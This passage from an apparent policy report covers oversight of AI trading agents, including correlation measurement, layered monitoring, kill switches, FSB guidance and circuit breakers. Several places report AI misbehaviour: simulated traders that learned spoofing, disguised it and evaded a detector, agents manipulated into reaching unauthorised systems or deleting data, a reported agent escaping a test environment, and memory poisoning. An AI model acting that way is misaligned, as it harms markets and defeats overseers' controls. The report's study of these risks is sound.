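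But the index doesn't measure how similarly different models act. Suppose two agents on the same model have a correlation of 0.4, and two on different models have a correlation of 0.2. With an index of 0.38, the average correlation is 0.38 × 0.4 + 0.62 × 0.2, or about 0.28. Spreading the trading evenly over ten models would reduce the index to 0.10 but the average correlation only to 0.22, so a regulator that tracked only concentration would overestimate the improvement.

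### Measuring likeness from real orders

Likeness here means r, the correlation between two agents' executed orders, averaged over all pairs of agents, as in Gong's model. Fifty agents form 1,225 pairs, but a regulator doesn't need to calculate each correlation separately.

It could divide the day into five-minute intervals and add up each agent's purchases minus its sales in each one. It would then compare the variance of the agents' combined order with the sum of their individual variances. If the agents act independently, the two should be about equal. If they trade in similar sizes, the ratio between them is 1 + (N−1)r, so:

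r = (ratio − 1)/(N − 1)

If 50 agents have a ratio of 8, r = 7/49, or about 0.14. Even with r this low, the agents provide only as much variety as about six independent ones (50/8). When agents differ greatly in size, the regulator can calculate r as (V − S) / (D² − S), where V is the combined variance, S is the sum of the individual variances, and D is the sum of the standard deviations. This gives larger agents more weight, which is appropriate because their orders move prices more.

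A full day of trading gives a fairly good estimate of r. An eight-and-a-half-hour day has 102 five-minute intervals, and if these are roughly independent observations, r in this example probably lies between about 0.12 and 0.17. Ten one-minute observations from a sudden crisis would give a much wider range, about 0.07 to 0.22. Officials could also count how many agents are selling. If fifty independent agents were equally likely to buy or sell, about 25 would be selling at any moment, and 40 sellers would be extremely unusual.

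A high figure doesn't prove that shared models are the cause, since people also sell together when a central bank unexpectedly raises interest rates. Like researchers, the regulator would need to compare the agents with people who have similar mandates and with agents that run on other models.

Firms will not want competitors to see their orders, and some will not want a regulator to have a live feed either. *The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) suggests secure multiparty computation as one possible protection, which lets several parties calculate a joint result without revealing their individual data.

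In a simple version, each fund hides its order behind random numbers that cancel out when the reports are added together. Suppose fund A sells £5 million of bonds, B sells £2 million and C buys £4 million. A and B privately agree on the number 17, A and C on 8, and B and C on 30. In each pair, one fund adds the number to its order and the other subtracts it. A reports −5 + 17 + 8 = 20, B reports −2 − 17 + 30 = 11, and C reports 4 − 8 − 30 = −34. The reports add up to −3, which is the true combined order in millions of pounds, but the regulator can't work out a fund's order from its report alone. If each fund also reports the variance of its own orders, the regulator can estimate r.

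Under full secrecy, however, a regulator would not know which firms to call, because it could not attribute behaviour to anyone. Attribution is part of observing agents. Regulators could compromise by receiving orders under coded names, with a separate office holding the key and releasing it only after an alert. Some firms may still object, because a large fund's trading can be recognisable without its name.

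### Why calm markets can mislead

Suppose fifty agents have an r of 0.02 on 248 ordinary trading days. On the year's other two days, prices fall sharply, r rises to 0.6 and each agent trades three times its usual amount. If s is the size of a typical order on an ordinary day, the standard deviation of the agents' combined order is about 10s on ordinary days and 117s on the two bad ones. A regulator that calculated r from the whole year's data would get only about 0.06.

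Behaviour can change this abruptly because some rules have no effect until something goes wrong. An agent that must sell after its fund loses 5% may behave exactly like one without that rule until the loss occurs. In an article for the Systemic Risk Centre, Danielsson and Uthemann give a related warning that dashboards based on past performance and practices can miss new risks because of how they are built.

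Calculating r only for the worst days would help, but there are few such days, and the results go out of date. By the next crisis, many firms will have replaced their agents, or their suppliers will have updated the models.

### Giving different firms' agents the same test

Regulators can test how agents might react to a crisis before one happens by giving agents at different firms the same imaginary crisis and comparing what they do. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Does artificial intelligence pose a threat to financial stability?* (2025) describes a similar study of a run on a mutual fund. Different types of AI agent acted as investors and chose whether to redeem early for a smaller, certain payment or stay for a possibly larger one. Staying is risky when many others leave, because the fund may have to sell assets cheaply to pay them.

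A supervisor could adapt the idea for thirty firms and two hundred scenarios, half calm and half severe. Each firm would run a copy of its agent in a closed system, with its usual prompts, data and limits. The firm would run every scenario several times, since a language model can give different answers to the same question. It would report only the percentage of its holdings that the agent bought or sold. The supervisor would then calculate r separately for the calm and severe scenarios. An r of 0.1 in calm scenarios and 0.5 in severe ones would show that the agents act more alike under stress, a danger that months of ordinary trading data might not reveal.

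The same test could check a model update before firms install it. If the new version made thirty agents respond more alike to ambiguous statements, their firms could keep the old version while the supplier investigated.

Members of the Bank of England's consortium also noted that errors shared by many firms may build up slowly and become apparent only when someone compares the firms, so testing for contagion might have to involve several firms at once. They favored war games that explore how a failure might develop, rather than forecasts of particular outcomes.

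Answers to a fixed set of questions do not show how agents react to each other. Testing that would take several rounds, as in the Bank's exercise with real firms. Agents may also recognise the test, and firms that know the scenarios in advance can train their agents to give reassuring answers. Supervisors could use new scenarios each time and check the answers against agent logs from real days that resembled those scenarios.

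### Deciding when to raise an alert

A monitor that checks one market every five minutes makes about 25,500 checks a year. If one check in a thousand produces a false alarm, officials will get about 26 a year. If the market also has two dangerous episodes a year and the monitor catches both, about 93% of its alerts will still be false. With fifty such markets, officials would face five false alarms every trading day and might soon stop taking them seriously.

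Raising the threshold would reduce the false alarms but make the monitor slower to detect a real problem. Officials could do better by combining different kinds of evidence. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) examine how features of AI such as model uniformity and speed interact with older sources of systemic risk, including borrowing, common exposures and liquidity mismatches. An alert could take these interactions into account. Fifty agents selling together are much more worrying if their funds have borrowed heavily and buyers are scarce than if the funds have plenty of cash.

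The right threshold also depends on what officials do next. A false alarm wastes little time if it only leads someone to look up a few codes, so the threshold for that can be low. Officials should need stronger evidence to call firms, and much stronger evidence than that to interrupt trading. Members of the Bank of England's consortium proposed a similar sequence for failures of AI systems. Firms would identify the kind of failure, specify the signals that reveal it, decide the minimum evidence needed to diagnose it, and prepare the controls to contain it.

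The consortium's members also suggested voluntary reporting of AI systems' outputs and a more standard format for incident reports. Voluntary reporting could begin quickly and help regulators learn which signals are useful. But the firms that volunteer may well be the ones with the best controls, so the figures could make the market look safer than it is.

Firms have a reason to adapt to any measure that has consequences for them. If regulators questioned every firm whose agent often sold within the same five minutes as others, a firm could program its agent to wait seven minutes. The agents would measure as less alike, but the market would still have to absorb the same sales within the hour. The delay might help by giving buyers time to arrive, as in Kohli's simulation, where spreading out sales reduced the worst falls. A firm could also report its agent's decisions under a trader's name,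 which would not help the market at all. Regulators could calculate r over several intervals, from a minute to a day, and inspect a sample of logs to see who or what had made the decisions.

### A proposal for four layers of oversight

Kurshan and colleagues have proposed a design that would connect most of these tools. It divides oversight into four layers, each with a different view of the agents.

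The layer closest to the agent is software that runs beside each model and checks its inputs and outputs. If the model breaches a limit, the software can slow or isolate it within milliseconds, and it records every intervention in a log that nobody can alter. The firm operates the next layer, which combines signals from thousands of these monitors with business information such as position limits. A risk manager could then see that twenty of the firm's agents were failing in the same way, even if each failure looked minor.

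In one layer, regulators would run their own agents to collect anonymised, combined data from many firms, add public market data and search for patterns that no single firm could see, such as collusion or growing dependence on one supplier. In the remaining layer, independent auditors would check the evidence, so that regulators need not rely only on firms' descriptions of their controls.

Kurshan and colleagues illustrate the design with spoofing, which means placing orders one doesn't intend to complete in order to move the price. A spoofer might place large orders to buy a share, wait for other traders to raise their prices, sell to them, and then cancel the orders. Earlier simulations had shown that trading systems could learn to do this without instruction. In one, a reinforcement learning trader whose only goal was profit discovered spoofing once it could place and cancel orders. In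 another, a model that generated orders learned to spoof and to disguise this as market making, the normal business of offering to buy and sell.

Researchers also tested remedies in those simulations. They paired the order-generating model with a second model trained to detect spoofing, and eventually the first model could avoid detection only by making markets without spoofing. For the reinforcement learning trader, they changed the training rewards and the ranking of possible actions to disfavor sequences that resembled known spoofing, which greatly reduced spoofing.

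The case study places these remedies at three levels. The detector would run alongside each model, a broader version would search all of a firm's orders for spoofing split among several agents, and a regulator's version would flag suspicious patterns across firms for people to investigate.

The earlier experiments are good evidence that a detector running alongside a single model can reduce a known kind of misconduct in a simulated market. They don't show that the four layers would work together. Kurshan and colleagues did not run the complete system, so they have no figures for how often it would raise false alarms, how quickly a warning would pass between layers, or how much it would cost. The experiments also didn't test detection across firms, which is the hardest part.

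Spoofing is also easier to recognise than correlated selling. A spoofer places large orders and cancels them just after a smaller trade in the opposite direction, and a detector can learn that pattern from one trader's records. When sixty agents sell the same bond, each sale may be proper on its own. A regulator would have to decide how much similarity is dangerous, and could not work that out from a database of past offences.

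Still, the proposal assigns each task to a layer that has the information to do it. The software running beside an agent can check a limit much faster than a regulator, and only the regulator can compare competing firms. Regulators could introduce the layers one at a time, beginning with a common log format, and see whether the early ones worked before paying for the rest.

### Continuous supervision with AI

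Even good data would be of little use if supervisors reviewed it only once a year. Michael Hsu, who led the OCC as acting comptroller until February 2025, writes in an essay for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025) that supervisors traditionally set their priorities every year through committees and carry most of them over from the year before. A bank examination can take a team of up to a dozen people six to twelve weeks. Hsu thinks that this worked reasonably well while banking changed slowly, but that supervisors must now set priorities continuously and actively look for what has changed.

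Hsu would match the intensity of supervision to the risk. Automated monitoring would handle checklists and required documents. Supervisors would use banks' risk reports and internal audits to continuously monitor matters that need more judgement, and would save full examinations for higher-risk matters, such as unusual banks, stress tests and comparisons across several banks. If the same approach were applied to agents, software could check every night that each trading agent had a register entry and an up-to-date model version. Supervisors could track concentration and how alike the agents act through the week, and send examiners to the firms whose agents had become most alike under stress.

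Breeden cited another piece by Hsu, *Cybernetic Financial Stability Monitoring*, when describing how AI could help central banks. Agents could combine numerical data with other information to suggest how current conditions might go wrong, possibly using a digital twin. An agent might detect that several funds had just changed models, that they held similar bonds, and that a central bank announcement was due soon. No single report would contain that warning, and a human analyst might not think to look for it.

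Hsu's essay proposes a plan for reorganising supervision but reports no trial of it. It concentrates on banks, although Hsu recognises that technology is blurring the line between banks and other firms. The focus on banks is a limitation for overseeing trading agents, because many of the firms most likely to use them are hedge funds and trading companies.

Danielsson and Uthemann would go further and connect the authorities' AI systems directly to those of private firms. In their article for the Systemic Risk Centre, they call such a link technically straightforward and suggest using it to test how firms' systems would respond to a shock or a new rule. A regulator's system might query sixty agents on what they would do if gilts fell by 5%, receive answers within minutes, and then query them again with the price changes those answers implied. The Bank of England's exercise with human managers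 took far longer to do the same.

The connection may be simple, but the questions could influence the answers. If sixty trading agents learn that the central bank is asking about a 5% fall in gilts, they may conclude that it expects one and start selling. The regulator would have to question isolated copies of the agents and delete the copies' memories afterwards. It would also need to check that the copies match the agents in use, because firms could otherwise connect a more prudent version.

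Danielsson and Uthemann suggest federated learning for sharing information between countries. Each authority trains a model on its own confidential data and shares only the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A central system then combines the weights into one model. Danielsson and Uthemann say there is practically no way to recover individual records from the weights. That may be too confident, since neural networks can memorise parts of their training data. An authority would want to test for such leaks before sharing anything. The method also works best when every authority records the same kind of data, so authorities would still need common identifiers and logs.

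Building an advanced AI system from scratch can cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and Danielsson and Uthemann think most authorities couldn't afford it. They recommend that authorities work with domestic suppliers instead, partly to keep control of confidential data. But those suppliers may well build on the same few foundation models that banks use.

If a regulator monitors agents using the same model they run on, its own agent may make the same mistakes. Suppose a trading agent misreads 5% of central bank statements, and the regulator's agent also misreads 5%. If their mistakes are independent, both will misread 0.25% of statements. If both run on the same model and make identical mistakes, both will misread 5%, twenty times as many. On that Tuesday, the regulator's agent might have read the ambiguous statement the same way the sixty trading agents did and reported that their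 selling was justified.

Choosing a model from another company would help only partly, because rival models often make similar mistakes. Regulators could get more protection from simple calculations that don't involve a language model. The variance ratio would have risen on Tuesday whatever the statement meant, and an analyst could have checked the arithmetic by hand. The ratio would also be harder to manipulate than a language model, which attackers might mislead with false news or carefully worded documents. Danielsson noted in December 2025 that no comprehensive defence against such attacks existed. Authorities could use language models to suggest explanations and scenarios, but leave the decision to raise an alert to simpler measures and the people responsible for them.

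## Limits on agents inside financial firms

The firm that runs an AI agent can act before regulators do. It decides what the agent may access, how much it may trade and who can switch it off, and the firm's software can enforce those decisions in milliseconds. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) published guidance on such controls in October 2026, and trading firms have been subject to binding rules on runaway algorithms for more than a decade.

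### Following one order

Suppose an agent manages £2 billion of gilts for a fund. At 2:03 p.m., after reading a central bank statement, it decides to sell £80 million of ten-year gilts and put the money into five-year gilts, which lose less if interest rates rise.

The order first has to fall within the agent's permissions. The agent's login to the trading system lets it buy and sell gilts for this fund, but not sell bonds the fund doesn't own, send cash elsewhere or change its own limits. The FSB's guidance calls this principle "least agency", meaning that an agent gets only the authority and access its task requires, according to *全球金融監管緊盯 AI 金融穩定委員會敲定 12 項準則嚴控自主代理風險* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of a law firm's analysis.

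A firm has to enforce an agent's permissions outside the agent, because the agent may not follow instructions in its prompt. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes a test at a large life insurer in which agents could be manipulated into trying to reach unauthorised systems, and one tried to delete data files. Controls outside the agent can also fail. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026).

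The trading limits come next. This agent may sell up to £100 million in one order and £150 million in a day. It sold £50 million in the morning, so the new £80 million order passes, bringing the day's total to £130 million. The firm also needs a combined limit for all its agents, since five agents with the same daily allowance could sell £750 million in a day.

The firm requires a trader's approval once an agent's sales exceed £60 million within an hour. If the threshold applied to single orders, the agent could avoid it by sending two orders of £40 million. It could do this without meaning to evade the threshold, because splitting a large sale is a normal way to get a better price. The trader sees the order, the central bank's statement and what the fund would own afterwards, as well as the agent's explanation.

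If the trader doesn't answer within five minutes, the request lapses. That default is sensible for this sale, but not for every action. If the fund had to raise cash by 3 p.m. to repay a lender, doing nothing could be the more dangerous choice. The firm therefore has to decide in advance, for each kind of action, what happens when no one answers.

Suppose a trader approves an agent's order to sell gilts, and software checks the order just before it leaves the firm. The agent has set a minimum price of £89.20 when the gilts trade at £98.20. The software rejects any price more than 1% away from the market price, so the agent corrects the figure and resubmits the order. The approval should cover only the order the trader saw, perhaps with a small tolerance on price. Otherwise an agent could get approval for one trade and send another.

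None of these checks would detect that the agent had misunderstood the central bank. The corrected order has a normal price and size, and a person has approved it.

### Stopping the agent and recovering

By 2:10 p.m. the agent has sold £30 million of the gilts, and a risk manager realises that it misread the statement. The manager uses a kill switch, a control that stops an agent from acting or cancels its orders. The switch should disable the agent's login and cancel the orders for the remaining £50 million directly in the trading system, without relying on the agent. It also has to stop any other agents that this one has instructed.

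The completed sales still stand. The fund now holds £30 million in cash that the agent had planned to invest in five-year gilts, because the shutdown came before the purchase. *Frontier and agentic AI*, a discussion paper from Dubai's financial regulator (DFSA), includes completing unfinished work and reconciling outcomes in its chapter on recovery.

Staff first compare the agent's log with the broker's records, since a trade may have gone through just before the cancellation. They then decide whether to buy the ten-year gilts back or finish the switch. If the price has risen by 0.5%, buying back £30 million of gilts costs an extra £150,000. The Financial Stability Board warned in its June 2026 draft that an agent's actions may be difficult or impossible to override or remedy. In this case, the buyers own the gilts and have no duty to return them.

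Before restarting the agent, the firm needs to find out what went wrong. If a model update caused the misreading, the firm could return to the previous version, provided the supplier still offers it. An attacker might also have planted false information in the agent's stored memory, an attack the FSB calls memory poisoning. Restarting the agent with the same memory would then bring the fault back. A cautious firm would test the agent on the afternoon's inputs and then let it trade in small amounts for a few days.

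### Why people cannot approve every action

A firm might try to avoid all this by having a person approve everything. Suppose it runs 50 agents, and each takes 40 actions an hour that affect money or customers. If a proper review takes two minutes, one person can do 30 an hour, so:

Reviewers needed = (50 × 40)/30 ≈ 67

The firm would employ more reviewers than agents. Six people would be enough if each review took ten seconds, but they would only have time to glance at the screen. These figures exclude the agents' intermediate steps, which can number in the hundreds for a single goal, according to the FSB. An error in any of those steps can spoil the result.

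Reviewers also lose concentration when almost everything is correct. If one action in a thousand is wrong, a person who reviews 30 an hour will see an error about once every 33 hours. The FSB's draft calls it a common misconception about AI that human involvement guarantees effective oversight. It also warns of automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output without thinking critically about it.

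Breeden called universal human approval unrealistic, and security specialists have reached a similar view. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) reported that keeping a human in the loop isn't always advisable for companies that will run thousands of agents.

The usual alternative is to ask for approval only when an action crosses a threshold. If 1% of the 2,000 hourly actions do so, one person can review them in 40 minutes. But actions tend to cross thresholds for size, losses or unusual prices on the same bad days. If the share rises to 20% during a sell-off, that person receives 400 requests in an hour and needs more than 13 hours to answer them. The firm would need extra reviewers on call, or a rule that makes its agents trade less when the queue grows.

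People can also approve a rule once and let software apply it many times. The FSB describes a large international bank whose AI systems monitor more than 80 million signals a day for signs of fraud. Spending one second on each signal would take about 2,800 people a full working day. The bank's agent looks for new patterns of fraud and proposes rules to detect them, and the fraud team approves each rule before the bank uses it. The agent has contributed to three quarters of the bank's rules on card fraud. It also helped reduce fraud losses by over 20% in a year, though the FSB doesn't say how much the agent contributed to the reduction.

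Human approval works for a fraud rule because the rule stays the same afterward. A trading agent that chooses its own steps has no fixed rule to approve, so people have to approve its goal and limits instead.

Where nobody approves an agent's individual actions, a person can still watch it and intervene, an arrangement often called human on the loop. Its weakness is that people react slowly. If an agent sells £1 million of bonds every second and a supervisor takes 30 seconds to notice a problem and stop it, the agent sells another £30 million in that time. The automatic limits therefore determine how much damage the agent can do before a person reacts. Another AI system could notice problems faster, and the FSB's draft says effective monitoring may require one, but that system might make the same mistakes as the agent.

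### Lessons from algorithmic trading

Trading firms faced the problem of reaction time long before AI agents. The EU's 2017 regulation on algorithmic trading requires an investment firm to have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every trading venue it uses. The firm must know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. It must also block orders that are too large or too far from the market price, and its monitoring systems must raise alerts within five seconds of a problem. If an algorithm repeats the same trade too many times, the system must disable it until a designated person turns it back on.

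An agent that places orders for an investment firm with little human involvement would normally fall under these rules already, because they apply whatever kind of software a firm uses. But they fit agents imperfectly, because cancelling an agent's orders on every exchange doesn't stop it from emailing a dealer or instructing a bank.

In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) market access rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers with direct access to an exchange or similar trading system to have automatic controls that reject orders above preset credit or capital limits, as well as orders that look like mistakes. The broker must run these controls itself, so a hedge fund's agent can't trade past them even if the fund has set no limits of its own.

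The rule was already in force when Knight Capital, a large American broker, lost about $460 million on 1 August 2012. Knight was introducing new software for sending orders to the market, and a technician had failed to copy it to one of eight servers. That server still contained a function that Knight had stopped using years earlier, and the new orders activated it. The old function no longer detected when a customer's order was complete, so it kept trading. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, 212 customer orders led to more than four million trades in about 45 minutes.

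Knight had several controls, but they did not work together. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but the firm had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. The account that collected the unwanted trades had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block an order. The firm accumulated about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions. At the average pace of accumulation, an automatic $2 million limit would have stopped the trading in about a second.

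While trying to fix the problem, Knight's staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which caused those servers to run the old function too. The firm had no clear procedure for disconnecting from the market while it looked for the cause.

The Knight case is a good reason to set automatic limits and rehearse a shutdown. It is less helpful for learning to recognise a faulty agent, because millions of unwanted trades are easy to identify as an error, while the gilt agent's mistake was a single plausible sale.

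### The Financial Stability Board's twelve practices

The FSB's guidance, published in draft on 10 June 2026 and in final form on 15 October, covers much more than trading. It sets out twelve practices for financial firms of every kind. The first four concern the whole organisation, and the other eight individual uses of AI, from planning to operation. The table uses the practice names from DIGIT's list and gives an example of how each practice might apply to the gilt agent.

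| Practice | Example for the gilt agent |
|---|---|
| 1. Strategic direction and oversight | Directors decide whether agents may trade at all |
| 2. Governance and accountability | A named manager answers for the agent, and people independent of its developers review it |
| 3. AI risk management | The firm records the agent, its risks and its limits |
| 4. Organisational adaptability | The firm revises its controls and retrains staff as agents improve |
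| 5. Risk assessment | Staff rate the agent as high-risk because it can trade, and reassess it if its limits rise |
| 6. Technology selection | The firm considers whether a simpler program would do |
| 7. Data governance | Staff check the news and price feeds that the agent reads |
| 8. Explainability and transparency | If staff can't explain the agent's decisions, they give it tighter limits |
| 9. Performance management | The firm tests the agent before launch and monitors it afterwards |
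| 10. Human oversight | Large sales need a trader's approval |
| 11. Cyber and ICT security | Testers try to mislead the agent with false documents |
| 12. Third-party risk management | The firm prepares for an outage or an unannounced model change at its supplier |

The twelve headings stayed the same after the consultation, but the advice on agents became stricter. Reuters reported that the final version calls for more intensive human oversight of higher-risk uses and tells firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek a person's approval. The June draft had already acknowledged that people can't monitor agents' decisions in real time as the use of agents grows. Triggers allow closer oversight despite this limit by reserving people's attention for the actions that could do the most harm. According to 葉, the final report also recommends a unique identifier for every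 agent, so that a firm can tell its agents' actions from its employees'.

The FSB also dropped a comparison between agents and staff. In June it had suggested that firms might adapt their human resources controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees", according to TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*. The comparison had some merit, since agents, like employees, need an identity, access rights and somebody responsible for them. The final version says instead that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

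Managers rely on employees to understand what an instruction leaves out. A trader told to avoid further losses knows that this doesn't mean selling the entire portfolio at any price, but an agent may not know this. Employees also change gradually and one at a time, while a supplier can alter every copy of an agent overnight. A good record last month is therefore weaker evidence of how an agent will behave today than of how an employee will.

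None of the twelve practices is binding. The FSB describes them as a menu firms can choose from according to their size and the risks they take, and following them doesn't excuse a firm from local law. However, the FSB's members include authorities from 25 jurisdictions, and the law firm Skadden, whose analysis 葉 summarised, expects the practices to shape regulators' policies there.

Financial firms prefer the practices to remain flexible. The FSB (2026) lists replies from American, German and Spanish banking associations, insurers and specialists in AI standards. The Global Financial Markets Association, a trade body for large banks and other market firms, broadly supported the draft but wanted the practices to stay principles rather than become prescriptive rules (GFMA, 2026). JPMorgan likewise opposed uniform controls. Flexibility suits a technology that changes every few months, and a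 small lender's chatbot doesn't need the same controls as a trading agent. But a firm can also use that flexibility to set its approval threshold so high that no order ever needs a person's approval.

American regulators are still gathering information about agents. The federal banking agencies left them out of their April 2026 guidance on models and promised to ask for public comment. The ABA Banking Journal (2026) reported on 4 December that New York's financial regulator had issued a request for information on the agents that financial companies use. The regulator says the answers will inform future regulation.

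### When every firm's controls work

Even if all sixty firms in the earlier example had adopted the twelve practices and enforced them perfectly, the sell-off would still have happened. Each firm lets its agent sell up to £60 million of gilts without approval, and every agent's sale that Tuesday was below that threshold. Together, the agents could sell up to £3.6 billion without anyone's approval.

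Better judgement by the agents might not help. If the central bank's statement was bad news for gilts, each agent was right to sell and its firm had no error to correct. Halving every firm's limit would halve the maximum total sales, but it would also obstruct sales that funds need to make. No firm could tell whether its limit was low enough, because that depends on how many other firms are selling.

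In its draft, the FSB acknowledges the danger of firms acting alike. Under the twelfth practice, a firm should consider the concentration of its suppliers, but it can examine only its own contracts. OpenAI's earlier paper *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* also includes a section on correlated failures.

Kill switches can add to the danger if many firms use them at once. Suppose buyers are bidding for £1 billion of gilts close to the current price, and £600 million of those bids come from agents running on one model. When the model's supplier announces a serious fault, every firm follows its procedures and shuts its agent down within a minute, which cancels the agents' bids and leaves £400 million. A pension fund that then sells £500 million of gilts exhausts the remaining bids and drives the price down, although it could have sold the same amount close to the original price an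 hour earlier. The lower price may then force funds with loss limits to sell as well.

American officials who investigated the flash crash of 2010 found that many automated trading systems paused, as designed, when prices moved sharply. Each pause protected a firm from trading on unreliable prices, but together the pauses removed buyers when sellers most needed them.

Firms could make a shutdown less abrupt by first stopping an agent from opening new positions, and by handing its existing bids to a simpler program or a human trader instead of cancelling them. The replacement would have to check those bids first, because the agent may have set them at the wrong prices. Firms could also choose different thresholds from one another for intervening. In Kohli's simulation, varied thresholds for cutting risk helped reduce the worst market falls, which gives some support to the industry's case against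 uniform controls.

Even so, a risk manager about to use a kill switch can't tell whether fifty-nine other firms are about to use theirs, though the trading venue can at least see the bids disappearing.

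## Halting trading across a market

A trading venue can halt trading for every firm at once. Stock exchanges in many countries do this automatically when prices fall far enough, under preset rules called circuit breakers. The rules apply whatever the cause, so an exchange doesn't need to know whether AI agents are selling. In June 2026, Breeden raised the idea of a market-wide kill switch for faulty AI models. To use it, somebody would have to find out very quickly that a model was at fault.

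### How circuit breakers work

American exchanges adopted market-wide circuit breakers in 1988, a year after the Dow Jones index lost 22.6% in a day. The current rules compare the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, with its previous day's close.

| Fall in the index | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | Trading stops for 15 minutes | Trading continues |
| 13% | Trading stops for another 15 minutes | Trading continues |
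| 20% | Trading stops for the day | Trading stops for the day |

Exchanges, the brokers' regulator and advisers from trading firms set out the procedure in the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021).

1. Each morning, a shared data system calculates the index values that would amount to falls of 7%, 13% and 20%.
2. From 9:30 a.m., the system receives a new index value every second and compares it with those levels.
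3. If the index has fallen 7%, the system alerts the exchanges, which stop trading in more than 9,000 shares and funds. The options exchanges stop too.
4. After 15 minutes, the main exchange for each share holds an auction, which gathers the waiting orders and matches buyers with sellers at a single price. Normal trading then resumes.

The 7% and 13% halts can each happen only once a day, so trading won't halt repeatedly if the index hovers around one of those thresholds.

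The exchanges arrived at these thresholds by trial and error. In October 1997, a fall of about 4.5% triggered a halt, and a further fall after the reopening closed the market for the day. SEC staff saw little evidence that buyers had run out, and the exchanges widened the thresholds to 10%, 20% and 30%. Those proved too wide in 2010, so the exchanges narrowed them to today's levels.

Individual shares have their own limits. In June 2010 the SEC approved a five-minute halt for any covered share whose price moved 10% within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). That rule acted only after the price had moved. In April 2013 exchanges began replacing it with price bands, known as limit up-limit down, which block trades outside a set range. If a large company's shares have averaged $100 over the past five minutes, the band might run from $95 to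 $105. If offers to sell at $95 are still unfilled after 15 seconds, trading in the share stops for five minutes and reopens with an auction. The band moves with the average, so it prevents a share from falling a long way in one second but not over an afternoon.

### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues studied the S&P 500 futures market, where the collapse began. Times below are in New York time.

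| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | A mutual fund group starts a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth $4.1 billion |
| 2:45:28 p.m. | Fewer than 1,050 contracts' worth of buy orders remain, under 1% of that morning's level, and the exchange pauses trading |
| 2:45:33 p.m. | Trading resumes, prices steady and then begin to rise |
| 2:40–3:00 p.m. | More than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds take place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level |
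| 3:08 p.m. | The futures are almost back to their earlier price |

The fund's program was set to account for 9% of the previous minute's trading, regardless of price. When other traders passed contracts rapidly among themselves, volume rose, so the program sold faster.

The five-second pause came from Chicago Mercantile Exchange software that checks whether a chain of automatic sell orders is about to push the price down by more than six index points, roughly half a percent at the time. Traders could add, change or cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange executed none until it reopened with an auction. This gave new buyers time to arrive. They were needed because the fund was selling 75,000 contracts, and the professional intermediaries that Kirilenko and colleagues identified never held more than about 6,000 between them.

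One episode can't prove that the pause caused the recovery, because the low price also gave traders a reason to buy. Still, the pause is the best example of a halt fast enough for automated traders, and a person could not have ordered it in time.

The pause also covered only one product, and many individual shares and funds kept falling after the futures had started to recover. The market-wide circuit breaker was not triggered because the Dow fell about 9%, short of the 10% threshold. Under the rules at the time, even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading after 2:30 p.m.

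### The halts of August 2015

On the morning of 24 August 2015, after a sell-off that began in China, the new price bands repeatedly halted trading. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reported 1,278 halts, with 327 exchange-traded products affected. Most of these products were exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold a basket of shares and trade like a single share.

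A dealer prices an ETF by adding up the value of the shares in it. On the morning of August 24, the New York Stock Exchange's own safeguards kept nearly half of the securities that ETFs held from trading at the opening, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Dealers could not value those holdings reliably or hedge by selling them. The ETFs fell sharply and hit their own price bands.

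On August 24, 2015, prices moved enough to pause trading in 302 of 1,569 ETFs, about a fifth. SEC researchers Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, traced the pauses to a surge in trading combined with a withdrawal of buy and sell offers. An ETF's size, usual trading volume and usual supply of offers did not predict whether it would pause. These statistics could also mislead a regulator trying to predict which markets would fail if AI agents withdrew.

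The episode shows the risk of halting trading in only part of a connected market. If officials halted gilts but not gilt futures, a dealer could still trade the futures but would have to guess the price of the underlying bonds.

### The halts of March 2020

The market-wide breaker operated four times in March 2020, as the Covid pandemic spread.

| Date | Time of the 7% fall | Lowest point that day | Close |
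|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The circuit breakers worked, and on 16 March they halted trading one second after the market opened. All S&P 500 shares resumed trading within 15 minutes of each halt ending, and the auctions attracted enough orders to keep trading going. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group also found that prices varied less from second to second after trading resumed. It concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm.

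That conclusion is plausible but hard to test. Three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, when prices are usually most volatile, so prices would have calmed somewhat without them. An exchange trade body also found that selling pressure eased after the halts, though the gap between buying and selling prices widened, according to Investment Executive. Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, saw no obvious signs that the market had stopped functioning as it approached the threshold, and told Vereckey in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that it would probably have been fine without the halts.

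The one weakness was that the futures exchange did not receive the automatic alert. Its staff instead joined a conference call and stopped trading by hand when they heard of the breach. This took about a minute each time, and about 4,400 contracts were traded during these delays. A minute was tolerable in 2020, but agents that trade in seconds could move a lot of selling into whichever market was still open.

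### Whether traders rush to sell before a halt

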